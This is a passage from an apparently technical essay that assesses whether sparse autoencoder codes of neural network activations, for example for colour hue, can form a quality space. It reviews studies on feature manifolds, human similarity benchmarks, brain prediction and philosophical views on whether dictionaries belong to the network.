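The value hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j are related after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives further information about the other. The method then searches for groups of latents with strong couplings, positive or negative, and checks that each group's codes vary along only a few dimensions.

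Negative couplings are useful because latents that tile a manifold may seldom be active together. Suppose 10 percent of inputs involve colour, with all hues equally common. Each of the eight latents is then active on 2.5 percent of inputs. If two of them were unrelated, they would both be active on about 625 inputs in a million. Latents for neighbouring hues are both active on 12,500, and latents for opposite hues are never active together. Both departures from chance are easy to detect, but they would be much harder to detect for rare shades. If two latents were each active on 0.1 percent of inputs, they would both be active by chance on only one input in a million, so finding no such input would mean little.

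Decoder cosine is a less reliable guide to which latents belong together. In the eight-latent dictionary, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71, but latents 90 degrees apart have a cosine of 0, like unrelated ones. Engels and colleagues' method can still find the whole circle, because it links latents with similar directions and groups all those connected by a chain of links. It would miss the circle in the four-latent dictionary, where no two directions have a positive cosine.

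Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but cosine similarity between decoder directions and ordinary correlation didn't. The test used only nine latents, all chosen in advance. A simpler measure did as well as the Ising model by counting how often one latent is active when another is. The result is therefore better evidence for using activity statistics over decoder directions than for using the Ising model in particular. Without being given the groups, the Ising method also recovered colour, temperature and political bias, and found a new manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

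Grouping offers a partial answer to the question of which overlaps between decoder directions count as resemblance. An investigator can keep the overlaps within each group and drop those between groups:

distance² = Σ_G ‖D_G(cᵢ,G − cⱼ,G)‖²

Here D_G contains the decoder directions for group G, and cᵢ,G is the part of input i's code that belongs to that group. For the hue circle, the formula restores distances of 1.41 and 2 for hues 90 and 180 degrees apart, and removes any overlap between hue and French. Editing overlaps one at a time can produce a negative squared distance, but this formula can't, because it is a sum of squares. It does depend on sorting the latents into groups correctly, which is difficult if one latent helps to represent two manifolds.

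Another option is to use the group of latents only to choose which part of the raw activation to measure. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of displaying days and colours, using three latents for each manifold. Projecting the raw activations onto the space spanned by the three latents' decoder directions preserved the continuous shape better than the other methods, including using the latents' values as coordinates.

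Projecting activations onto a three-dimensional space leaves some interference from unrelated features. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector of length 1 has a projection of about √(3/4096), or 0.027, onto such a space. If sixty unrelated features of length 1 are active, their combined error is about 0.21, more than twice the distance between hues five degrees apart on a circle of radius 1 (0.09). Using the same sentence for each colour word would help, because features that stay constant cancel out when the investigator subtracts one activation from another.

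### How many latents a manifold can use up

Tiling could also affect what else the dictionary learns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing latents among features. A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent. Adding latents for a manifold may keep reducing the loss, because each latent can cover a smaller region and be active less often. If the manifold is common, another latent for it may reduce the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

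In this model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the dictionary represents grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller, the share of latents that represent new features falls towards zero as the dictionary grows.

They simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold, all the others are either present or absent, and α is 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The gain from the n-th latent on the manifold is about βn^−(1+β), while the gain from finding the i-th feature is i^−1.5. If β is 0.05, the two gains are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the dictionary has found about 3 million features.

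The simulation makes two unrealistic assumptions, that every latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. It also assumes that a manifold's loss keeps falling as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues tested this last assumption by training dictionaries on artificial shapes. For hollow spheres in many dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The dictionaries had learned a pair of opposite latents for each axis, like the four-latent version of the hue circle.

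The varying distance is probably more realistic, because Engels and colleagues found that their circles varied in strength as well as angle, and colours vary in saturation as well as hue. This is the best reason to think that the extreme case does not occur in real dictionaries, although Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

They also looked for crowded directions in real dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In one dictionary with about 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was a latent that never became active. This counts against very fine tiling, but not against the coarser tiling that matters for a colour space, because latents spaced evenly around a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours only once there are about 26 of them. In the image model Inception-v1, more latents had very close neighbours, though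 some may be duplicates.

These results are compatible with dilution in Llama. A dictionary can distort comparisons between codes by spreading hue over dozens of latents, without using millions.

### Whether the codes are smooth as well as sparse

The codes are sparse by design. In the eight-latent example, they are also smooth in roughly the consciousness indicator's sense, but only between hues close enough to share latents.

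Even over short distances, whether the code changes smoothly depends on the dictionary's design. Suppose a JumpReLU threshold sets every value below 0.3 to zero. As the hue moves from 13 to 14 degrees, the latent centred at 45 degrees jumps from zero to 0.31, and the code moves by the same amount. Between 20 and 21 degrees, where both latents are already active, the code moves by only 0.03. An investigator relying on the codes would conclude that the network is ten times better at telling apart hues near 13.5 degrees than near 20.5, although the threshold causes the whole difference. TopK can cause similar jumps when one latent displaces another.

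The evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the ten most active latents against the year and found that some had smooth, overlapping curves, while others had curves that repeated every ten years. For hue, they describe latents with mixed selectivity, which respond to more than one part of the range. These results don't measure whether equal changes in hue produce similar changes in the whole code.

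An investigator can measure how smoothly a dictionary's code changes with hue by moving through the hues in small, equal steps and recording how far the code and the raw activation move each time. If the code jumps where the raw activation changes gradually, the dictionary has introduced the jump. If both jump at the boundary between blue and green, the network itself may separate the two colors sharply. Investigators should test each dictionary for smoothness, because the current evidence doesn't justify assuming it.

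### Methods that learn manifolds directly

Several newer methods represent each feature with a small space instead of a single direction, which suits continuous qualities better. *Block-sparse featurizers*, for example, divide the code into blocks of latents. The version studied in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) keeps the k blocks with the largest overall values and sets the rest to zero. The latents in an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so a single block can represent the whole colour circle.

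With a two-dimensional block for hue, the codes for 0, 90 and 180 degrees are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their distances from the first code are 0, 1.41 and 2, so the hues are in the right order without chaining. The block's axes are arbitrary, but rotating them doesn't change these distances. The investigator still has to choose the block size, and a block can switch on or off abruptly.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses blocks, but adds a penalty that reduces the number of dimensions each one uses. A block can then use only as many dimensions as its feature needs, perhaps two for hue alone and three for hue, saturation and lightness. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a single wide enough block can contain a whole feature and that optimal training recovers the feature's space.

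Another approach divides activation space into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe each activation by the centre of its region and its position relative to that centre in a local ten-dimensional space. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In tests of whether a method could isolate a property and change the model's answer, their method usually scored higher than sparse autoencoders. When the property was a city's continent, for example, it scored 86 percent on Gemma, compared with 72 percent for sparse autoencoders.

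But regions can tile a manifold, just as latents can. Shafran and colleagues found that 61 percent of the regions they examined shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A colour circle might therefore be spread across several regions, each with its own local axes, and the investigator would have to connect them. Using more regions also made each one narrower, so the result still depends on a chosen size. When Bhalla and colleagues trained their own version, it explained only about 55 percent of the variance, much less than their sparse autoencoders did.

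Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that multiply two measurements of the activation:

fⱼ(y) = (lⱼ·y)(rⱼ·y)

Combinations of such latents can describe curved shapes. For instance, y₁² + y₂² is constant around a circle. In a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, the method found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. The researchers picked their examples from about 50 candidates, roughly half of which showed some curved structure. The overall reconstructions of autoencoders trained from different seeds were over 99 percent similar, but this figure doesn't compare their individual latents.

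The values of these latents would make a poor quality space on their own, because reversing the sign of an activation leaves every fⱼ unchanged. If hues lay on a circle centred at zero, opposite hues would have identical codes. Dooms and Gauderis instead use the latents to find a three-dimensional space and project the original activations onto it, much as Bhalla and colleagues did with groups of ordinary latents.

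## Testing dictionary spaces against raw activations

Several studies have compared sparse codes with raw activations, but nearly all measured agreement with something outside the network. Some tested whether the similarities between a network's states match human judgements, and others tested how well those states match the states of another network or a brain. Neither kind of agreement shows that a space predicts what the network itself can tell apart, which a quality space has to do.

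If a network responds to red and green patches in exactly the same way, a measure that places the two colours together is right about the network but will score badly against the judgements of people with normal colour vision. A measure that separates them because an unused difference remains in the activations will score well, even though it is wrong about the network. Comparing the network with a second one doesn't help, since both could contain the same unused difference.

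### Human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments. Participants in those experiments had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with raw vectors from more than 40 language models.

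To test categories, they sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories and scored the match by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the context-free vectors that models first assign to words, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. To test typicality, they ranked items by the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared this ranking with the human one. Most correlations were below 0.2. The layers best at separating categories did worse on typicality than the context-free vectors.

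Bolik and colleagues repeated both tests with sparse codes. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the activation at that word in eight language models. For the raw measure, they averaged the activations over the word's tokens and took cosines between the averages. For the codes, which came from 35 dictionaries in all, they took the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active latents. For each model, the table shows the highest AMI over its layers, with the best dictionary.

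| Model | Raw cosine | Jaccard, best dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Bolik and colleagues conclude that sets of active latents don't recover human categories better than raw activations do. The table somewhat favors the sets of active latents, because there were six dictionaries to choose from for each Gemma model. Only four of the 35 dictionaries beat the raw activations, and all four belong to the Gemma group with the most active latents. However, the dictionaries with a medium number of active latents had fewer chances at a high score because they cover only some layers.

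The absolute scores depend heavily on the procedure. For context-free vectors, Bolik and colleagues found an AMI of about 0.1, compared with 0.45 in the original study. They used a different clustering method, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing scores within one study is therefore more informative than comparing them between the two.

Switching from cosine similarity between raw activations to Jaccard overlap replaces the activation with a code and also discards how strongly each latent is active. Computing cosine similarity between codes would have separated the two effects. Without that comparison, the result is clearer evidence against Jaccard overlap than against the dictionaries.

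Neither measure matched human typicality rankings well. For most categories, the correlations with human rankings scattered around zero for both Jaccard and raw cosine. Typicality is also a doubtful standard for a quality space, because people can easily tell a robin from a penguin regardless of which is the more typical bird.

Bolik and colleagues ranked the items in a category by Jaccard overlap of their codes and by raw cosine at the same layer. The two rankings were positively correlated across models and dictionaries, though far from identical. This correlation isn't evidence that training the dictionary achieved much, because a random ReLU encoder would also give codes that follow the raw similarities.

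### What an adjective does to a noun's code

If latents stand for separate properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each and looking only at the noun's own tokens. Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the latents active for the bare noun were no longer active once it had adjectives. This share rose with the number of adjectives, and the first adjective usually caused the largest increase. The share also tended to rise with depth, reaching about 50 percent in later layers for a single adjective.

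A loss of this size greatly reduces Jaccard overlap. Suppose the noun "shovel" has 100 active latents, and adding the adjective "yellow" removes 40 of them and brings in 40 others. The two codes then share 60 latents out of 140, an overlap of 0.43, even though a yellow shovel is just as much a shovel as any other.

It is unclear why the latents disappear. The Gemma dictionaries have a Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption (a narrow latent taking over from a general one), but they lost latents much as the others did, so absorption may not be the cause. Another possible cause is interference, which Bolik and colleagues tested by adding random combinations of latent directions to the activation for the bare noun. In some layers of the Gemma models, this removed about as many latents as real adjectives did, but it did so mainly in early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives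 grew with depth.

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at some earlier layer. At the noun, about 80 percent of these had an encoder value near zero instead of a strongly negative one, so they had faded with no sign of suppression. In Mistral 7B, nearly all had strongly negative values.

The adjective may also change what the network needs to represent at the noun. The lost-latent rate measures only the change in the codes, and the raw activations could also have moved far. A fairer comparison would put both changes on a common scale, for instance by checking under each measure whether "yellow shovel" is still closer to "shovel" than "yellow rake" is. For a colour space, the wording should stay identical and only the colour should change.

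### Odd-one-out choices

A larger human benchmark uses a simpler task, in which participants see three objects, such as a lion, a cat and a banjo, and pick the odd one out. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects in the THINGS database. Martin Hebart and colleagues turned these choices into a list of values for each object, using a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE).

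SPoSE gives every object a value of zero or more on each dimension, and a penalty pushes most values towards zero. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists. The chance that people pair objects i and j, and so reject the remaining object k, is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

With two dimensions, "animal" and "household", the lion might be (2, 0), the cat (1.5, 0.5) and the banjo (0, 2). The inner products are 3 for lion and cat, 1 for cat and banjo, and 0 for lion and banjo. The model predicts that people will reject the banjo 84 percent of the time, the lion 11 percent and the cat 4 percent.

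The published version has 66 dimensions. It looks like a human counterpart to a sparse dictionary, but the choices are direct evidence only for the similarities. The particular axes also depend on the penalty and the rule against negative values, both set by the investigators.

*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) derives such dimensions differently, by converting the human choices into a table of pairwise similarities and then factoring the table. It compares its predictions with those of the 66-dimensional version on choices held out from fitting. The prediction is always that people reject the object outside the most similar pair. An investigator could apply the same rule to raw activations and to sparse codes, and chance accuracy would be one in three.

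Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models with the human data, using the models' answers instead of their activations. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" about 128 objects. From each model's answers they built a 30-dimensional map, then rotated and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, matched people significantly better than models without it. The number of parameters had little influence.

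They preferred answers because nobody has a general method for finding the part of a model that encodes its knowledge of objects. But a model trained on a lot of human writing may answer that lions are similar to cats because people say so, whether or not its own states for the two are close together. Instruction tuning might also change how well a model answers without changing its states much. *Represented but misread* (2026) distinguishes between how a model encodes information in its activations and how it turns that information into an answer. It notes that simple classifiers trained on activations can recover some properties, such as whether a statement is true, better than the model's answers do.

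### Comparing one network with another

Longon and colleagues tested whether two networks look more alike when each is described by its sparse code instead of its raw activations. One of their scores, soft matching, finds the best pairing of one network's units with the other's and averages the correlations between paired units. In their pairs of toy networks with 16 or 32 neurons, latents (the units of the sparse code) matched much better than neurons did. In the 8-neuron networks, latents matched worse than neurons, perhaps because the two networks had learned different features.

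They then trained pairs of ResNet50 and pairs of ViT-B/16 image classifiers. In a late layer, latents matched better than neurons in both architectures. In a middle layer, latents matched better in ViT-B/16 but worse in ResNet50. These results suggest that latents are often better units of comparison than neurons. The results don't show that distances between codes are better than distances between activations, because soft matching doesn't measure distances.

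Longon and colleagues also used linear regression, which predicts each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. Latents generally gave better predictions than neurons did. When they predicted the other network's latents instead of its neurons, scores fell below the neuron-to-neuron level in every case except the largest toy networks. They suspect that errors from the two autoencoders add up.

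After their simulations with random projections, Liu and colleagues tested in three stages whether recovering the features restores the agreement between networks. They first used encoders trained on the true features. There were 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. When the layer had enough neurons for recovery, the features recovered from one network predicted the other network's neurons almost perfectly. Successful recovery guaranteed this result, because those neurons were weighted sums of the same features.

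Next, they trained autoencoders on the activations alone. The two networks' codes agreed almost as closely as the true features did, and much more closely than the raw activations. This is good evidence that dictionaries can undo superposition when its assumptions hold. But each dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, with the right number active, which investigators can't arrange when studying a real network.

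The last stage used 50,000 images and two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. For most of the layer pairs tested, one model's code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

### Where the gains could come from

A code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain anything about the input that the activation lacks. But it can make some of that information easier for a linear method to use, even without superposition. For example, if a neuron's value y is distributed symmetrically around zero and a neuron in another network has the value |y|, linear regression from y explains none of the variance in |y|, because the best-fitting line is flat. Two ReLU latents, max(y, 0) and max(−y, 0), add up to |y| exactly, so regression from them is perfect. With only one feature and one neuron, there is no superposition to undo, and the whole gain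 comes from the extra nonlinear dimension.

Longon and colleagues included a control for this, an autoencoder with the same architecture but random weights, which supplies extra dimensions and sparsity without having learned any features. In the regression test, where random and trained codes both predict the same neurons, the difference in how well they predict is a reasonable estimate of what training the dictionary adds. The improvement over raw neurons doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it also includes any gain from the extra dimensions alone.

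The same distinction matters when predicting brain activity. Longon and colleagues predicted brain scans of people viewing photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. In one participant, replacing neurons with latents improved the predictions by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for ViT-B/16, and three others showed similar patterns. These figures measure improvement over neurons, not over random codes.

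The test on DINO and CLIP has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders for each pair of models jointly, so that both would use the same latents. With a and b for the two models, the loss was

‖yₐ − Dₐcₐ‖² + ‖y_b − D_b c_b‖² + ‖y_b − D_b cₐ‖² + ‖yₐ − Dₐc_b‖²

The term ‖y_b − D_b cₐ‖² trains model a's code to predict model b's activations through a linear map, and the test then measured how well it did so. The raw activations were not optimised for this task. Liu and colleagues scored the predictions on held-out images, so memorisation doesn't explain the result, but a nonlinear predictor trained for this task should often beat linear regression whether or not the models use superposition.

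A more convincing version would train the two autoencoders separately and add random encoders as a control. It would also include an ordinary nonlinear predictor with no sparsity. If that predictor did as well as the shared code, there would be no reason to credit sparse features.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, matched single latents to single voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a brain scan measures. The strongest match across many voxels, latents, layers and models had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the best match for an average voxel was about 0.24. They calculated these similarities from the latents' values before ReLU, which are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Linear regression from the raw activations could therefore fit any voxel at least as well on the same images. The match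 is evidence about useful directions in activation space and has little bearing on sparse codes.

Even with perfect controls, success at linear regression would be weak evidence for a quality space, because regression can multiply one latent by ten and ignore another, while a distance between codes uses the values unchanged. A code could therefore predict brain activity very well and still place scarlet no closer to red than to turquoise.

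### The closest test of a network's own discriminations

No published study seems to have tested whether raw activations or sparse codes better predict which inputs a network can tell apart. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) comes closest, but it uses only raw activations. It studies categorical perception, in which two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary seem further apart than two equally spaced stimuli on the same side.

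Cacioli recorded the activations of six language models for numbers written in digits. Distances between the activations roughly followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, but with an extra jump between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. Adding a fixed jump to the logarithmic distances improved the fit at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. A larger jump appeared at 100, but there was none at 15 or between "cold" and "hot" temperatures.

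To see whether the jump affected behaviour, Cacioli asked the models which of two numbers was larger. Four models were right at least 99.9 percent of the time, and the other two performed at chance. Neither result shows which pairs are hard to tell apart, so Cacioli measured confidence instead, as the gap between the scores a model gave its two possible answers. In five of the six models, confidence was higher for pairs that crossed the boundary than for equally spaced pairs that didn't. The effect appeared at larger spacings but not at the smallest, which are the most relevant to a space built from just noticeable differences.

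When choosing a layer, it matters that one with a tidy arrangement may contribute little to the discrimination. Cacioli pushed the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.62, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At layer 16, the change was only 0.02, although the jump in the distances was clearest in the middle and later layers.

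### Running the test

An investigator could run the missing comparison on colour as follows.

1. Choose 72 hues, five degrees apart, with saturation and lightness fixed. For an image network these can be plain patches. For a language model they can be colour codes in a fixed sentence. This gives 2,556 pairs.
2. Choose a layer by intervention. Replace the activation for one hue with that for another, and keep a layer where the network's answers follow the replacement.
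3. Ask several questions about each hue, such as what it is called or whether it is warmer than a reference colour, and record the probability of each answer.
4. Calculate from these probabilities how well the answers distinguish each pair. If nearly all pairs are obvious or nearly all are indistinguishable, change the spacing or the questions.
5. Calculate the similarity of each pair by raw cosine, code cosine, Jaccard overlap and the decoder-weighted cosine. Remove any dominant direction from the activations beforehand, and include codes from random encoders.
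6. Take every combination of one pair that the network distinguishes and one that it doesn't. Count how often each measure rates the distinguished pair as less similar. Guessing scores 50 percent.
7. Repeat this with several dictionary sizes, five seeds at each size, and at least one other autoencoder design.

The fourth step needs care, because a network's probabilities almost always differ slightly between two inputs. If any difference counted, the network would distinguish every pair. One solution is to imagine an observer who sees a single answer, drawn at random according to the network's probabilities, and has to say which of two hues produced it. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the best possible observer is right in a share of trials equal to

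½ + ¼ Σ |p − q|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The investigator can then set a threshold, as experimenters do for people.

Suppose the network labels hue A "red" with probability 0.7 and "orange" with probability 0.3. The probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for hue B, and 0.2 and 0.8 for hue C. The observer is right 60 percent of the time for A and B, 65 percent for B and C, and 75 percent for A and C. With a threshold of 75 percent, A and C are just noticeably different, but the observer can't tell B from either. Clark builds an order of colours from this same pattern of matches.

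The measures make different predictions. The table compares two pairs of hues on the hue circle covered by eight latents, and the hues in each pair are 30 degrees apart.

| Pair of hues | Raw cosine | Decoder-weighted cosine | Code cosine | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 30° | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 22.5° and 52.5° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The hues at 0 and 30 degrees are as similar as those at 22.5 and 52.5 degrees by raw cosine, and nearly so by decoder-weighted cosine. The second pair is clearly more similar than the first by code cosine, but less similar by Jaccard overlap. The network's answers can show which prediction is right. The investigator should report pairs near the threshold separately, because any sensible measure will rate opposite hues as less similar than neighbouring ones, so that comparison doesn't help distinguish the measures.

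Pairs that share a hue aren't independent, so the 2,556 pairs provide much less evidence than 2,556 independent observations would. To estimate the uncertainty, the investigator should resample the 72 hues, not the pairs. A difference between two measures is also unconvincing if it is smaller than the spread between seeds.

A win for code cosine would favour the dictionary only if trained codes also beat random ones and kept their lead across sizes and seeds. In that case, later layers probably filter out much of the overlap that raw cosine includes. A win for the decoder-weighted cosine over raw cosine would need a different explanation, since both keep the overlaps. The dictionary would probably have left out variation that doesn't affect the answers.

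It would also help to include raw distances weighted by J, the matrix of each direction's effects on the network's outputs. This measure has an unfair advantage if the investigator calculates J from the same answers the measure has to predict. Calculating J from some questions and testing the measure on others would avoid this and show how much the other measures could improve.

A network that fails to distinguish two hues on a few questions may still use the difference between them on questions that the investigator didn't ask. *Represented but misread* distinguishes encoding from readout, which matters here too because further training can change how a model reads out its states. Two versions of a model could therefore have nearly the same activations but discriminate different colours, so the investigator should take the activations and the answers from the same version.

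## Whether the dictionary belongs to the network or to the investigator

Even if sparse codes predicted a network's colour discriminations better than raw activations did, the network would not have computed those codes. An investigator computes them afterwards, using a dictionary whose size and random seed they chose, and the network works the same way whether or not anyone does this.

Experimenters count just noticeable differences, and the result still describes the perceiver because another careful experimenter would get much the same numbers. So the fact that an investigator computes the sparse codes is not enough reason to reject them. The more serious problem is that two careful investigators can get different codes from the same activations. Either something in the network makes one set of codes right, or only what the two sets have in common should count as describing the network.

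### Features as what later layers respond to

Realists about features hold that the network itself has privileged directions and that a good dictionary finds them. Olah writes in *What is a Linear Representation?* that "directions are the meaningful units."

The way later layers work gives this view some support. A neuron in a later layer multiplies the activation by its weights, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function, for example

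ReLU(w·y + b)

This has the same form as one row of a sparse autoencoder's encoder. So the network computes many quantities of the same kind as those in the investigator's code, though it never computes the code itself. On the realist view, a latent belongs to the network if later layers respond to its direction separately from those of other latents, whether through one neuron or several.

Good reconstruction can't show whether a dictionary belongs to the network or to the investigator, but interventions could. Suppose a patch has the activation (4, 7.5), and two dictionaries both reconstruct it exactly. One has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The network's answers about hue depend only on the first coordinate, and its answers about lightness depend only on the second. The investigator removes one latent's contribution and checks what changes.

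| Direction removed | Activation afterwards | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 7.5) | Hue |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−2.2, 2.9) | Hue and lightness |

The selective effect favours the first dictionary. A realist would also want the effect to hold across many contexts and tasks, and would want whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct to have little effect of its own. Current dictionaries do not meet the last condition. Engels and colleagues found that what these dictionaries leave out still affects a model's predictions.

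Lewis Smith (2024) makes the best-known case against realism in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, but the essay expresses a personal view. It separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. Smith accepted the weak hypothesis, but finding more directions does little to support the strong one.

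One of Smith's arguments concerns knowledge that a system has without representing it anywhere in particular, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a deep search of possible continuations favoured it. The preference shows up in what the program does, but there may be no internal variable that stands for the reason. Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small language models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although their top-activating inputs suggested a narrower meaning.

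In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have said outright that the hypothesis was wrong. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands it, and any answer of the same kind raises the question again.

Much of this does not affect a colour space, which needs directions for colour but not a complete catalogue of everything the network does. The weak hypothesis allows such directions. Smith also knew of no evidence, even in toy models, that large enough dictionaries converge on a true set of features. That point is weaker now because TopK dictionaries have since recovered nearly all the true directions in one artificial dataset.

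Tacit representation is a harder problem for the realist. Suppose a network answers the same 50 questions about red, orange and blue. Its answers for red match its answers for orange on 45 questions, but match its answers for blue on only 10. The network treats red as more like orange than blue, yet this similarity could come from many separate circuits, with no latent for warmth or redness. Then no dictionary for a single layer, however good, would contain the similarity. The similarity might not show up in the distances between raw activations either.

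### Useful descriptions

An instrumentalist gives up the search for the true dictionary and treats each dictionary as one of many useful descriptions. Smith comes close to this position, regarding sparse autoencoders as approximations for exploring a model. Dennett's work supplies a precedent. We can predict what a calculator will do by assuming that it represents numbers and follows the rules of arithmetic, even if its circuits work differently. Similarly, an investigator could use a small dictionary to study broad colour categories and a large one to study shades, without claiming that the network contains either.

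This is reasonable advice for someone exploring a model, but it fits poorly with the idea of a quality space. Suppose two dictionaries predict every tested discrimination equally well, but one places scarlet closer to crimson and the other places it closer to pink. An instrumentalist has no grounds for calling either dictionary right, yet a quality space is supposed to determine which color is closer to scarlet.

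The instrumentalist can propose more tests that link scarlet to each of the other two shades through a chain of small discriminations. This would work, but then the discriminations would determine the space and the dictionary would only summarise them. Rosenthal could accept that, but the dictionary would then be no more the network's quality space than any other model that predicts the same results.

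### What all adequate dictionaries share

A third approach attributes to the network only the similarity comparisons that hold in every adequate dictionary. If scarlet is closer to crimson than to pink in some of these dictionaries but not in others, there is no fact about which is closer in the network, at least at that layer. If crimson and pink are both closer to scarlet than turquoise is in all of them, that comparison belongs to the network.

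How many comparisons hold across seeds depends on the distance measure. In the earlier example of three colour patches and three seeds, one of the three comparisons holds under Euclidean distance between codes, namely that A is closer to C than B is. Under city-block distance, two of the seeds give opposite results on every comparison, so none holds.

Real dictionaries may have more in common, since different seeds seem to produce different axes within roughly the same subspace. But the subspace alone doesn't determine any distances. The obvious way to get distances is to project the raw activations onto the subspace, which gives a raw distance with some directions left out.

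There is a more formal way to say when two sets of directions amount to the same thing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how closely each set can approximate the activations that a model really produces. Let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the nearest point that at most k directions from set F can build. The difference between sets F and G is then

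√(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

Two sets can be identical by this measure even if they share no directions. That suits the invariance approach, but the measure is too lenient for a quality space. Suppose F contains only (1, 0), G contains only (0, 1), and every activation lies on the diagonal between them. Both sets miss the activation (1, 1) by a distance of 1, and their errors are equal on every other activation too, so the measured difference is zero, even though F preserves only the first coordinate of each activation and G preserves only the second.

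The main weakness of the invariance approach is that it depends on which dictionaries count as adequate. If poor dictionaries count, almost nothing is invariant. If adequacy means accurate reconstruction, the dictionaries agree most surely on the reconstructed activations. The distances between these are approximately the raw distances, so the dictionaries become unnecessary. Agreement can also come from the method, as it does between random encoders. The invariance test gives good reason to reject a similarity that appears in only one dictionary, but the network could still never use a similarity that appears in all of them.

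### The same question about brains

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem, because patterns of activity in a brain area are similar to one another in many ways, and perhaps only some of these similarities shape experience. Fleming and Shea show in *Quality space computations for consciousness* that which similarities matter depends on the theory of consciousness.

| Type of theory | Where the relevant similarities are |
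|---|---|
| Localist | In the activity of sensory areas |
| Lean workspace or higher-order | In sensory areas, provided that a further process shares the sensory state or marks it as reliable |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | In later states that represent the sensory content again |

Suppose a network represents colour in an early layer and again in a later one, with different distances between the colours. By analogy, an investigator who accepts a localist or lean theory would look at the early layer, and one who accepts a full-content theory would look at the later one. On full-content theories, similarities that the later states don't reproduce can affect behaviour without contributing to experience. A measure could therefore predict the network's discriminations very well and still describe the wrong similarities.

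Fleming and Shea also distinguish two versions of the quality space hypothesis. On the modest version, a person experiences relations only between experiences they actually have, such as the red and the orange now in view. On the stronger version, the whole space affects each experience, so losing the ability to see turquoise would change what red is like. The stronger version predicts this change even if an experimenter restores the exact local pattern of activity for red.

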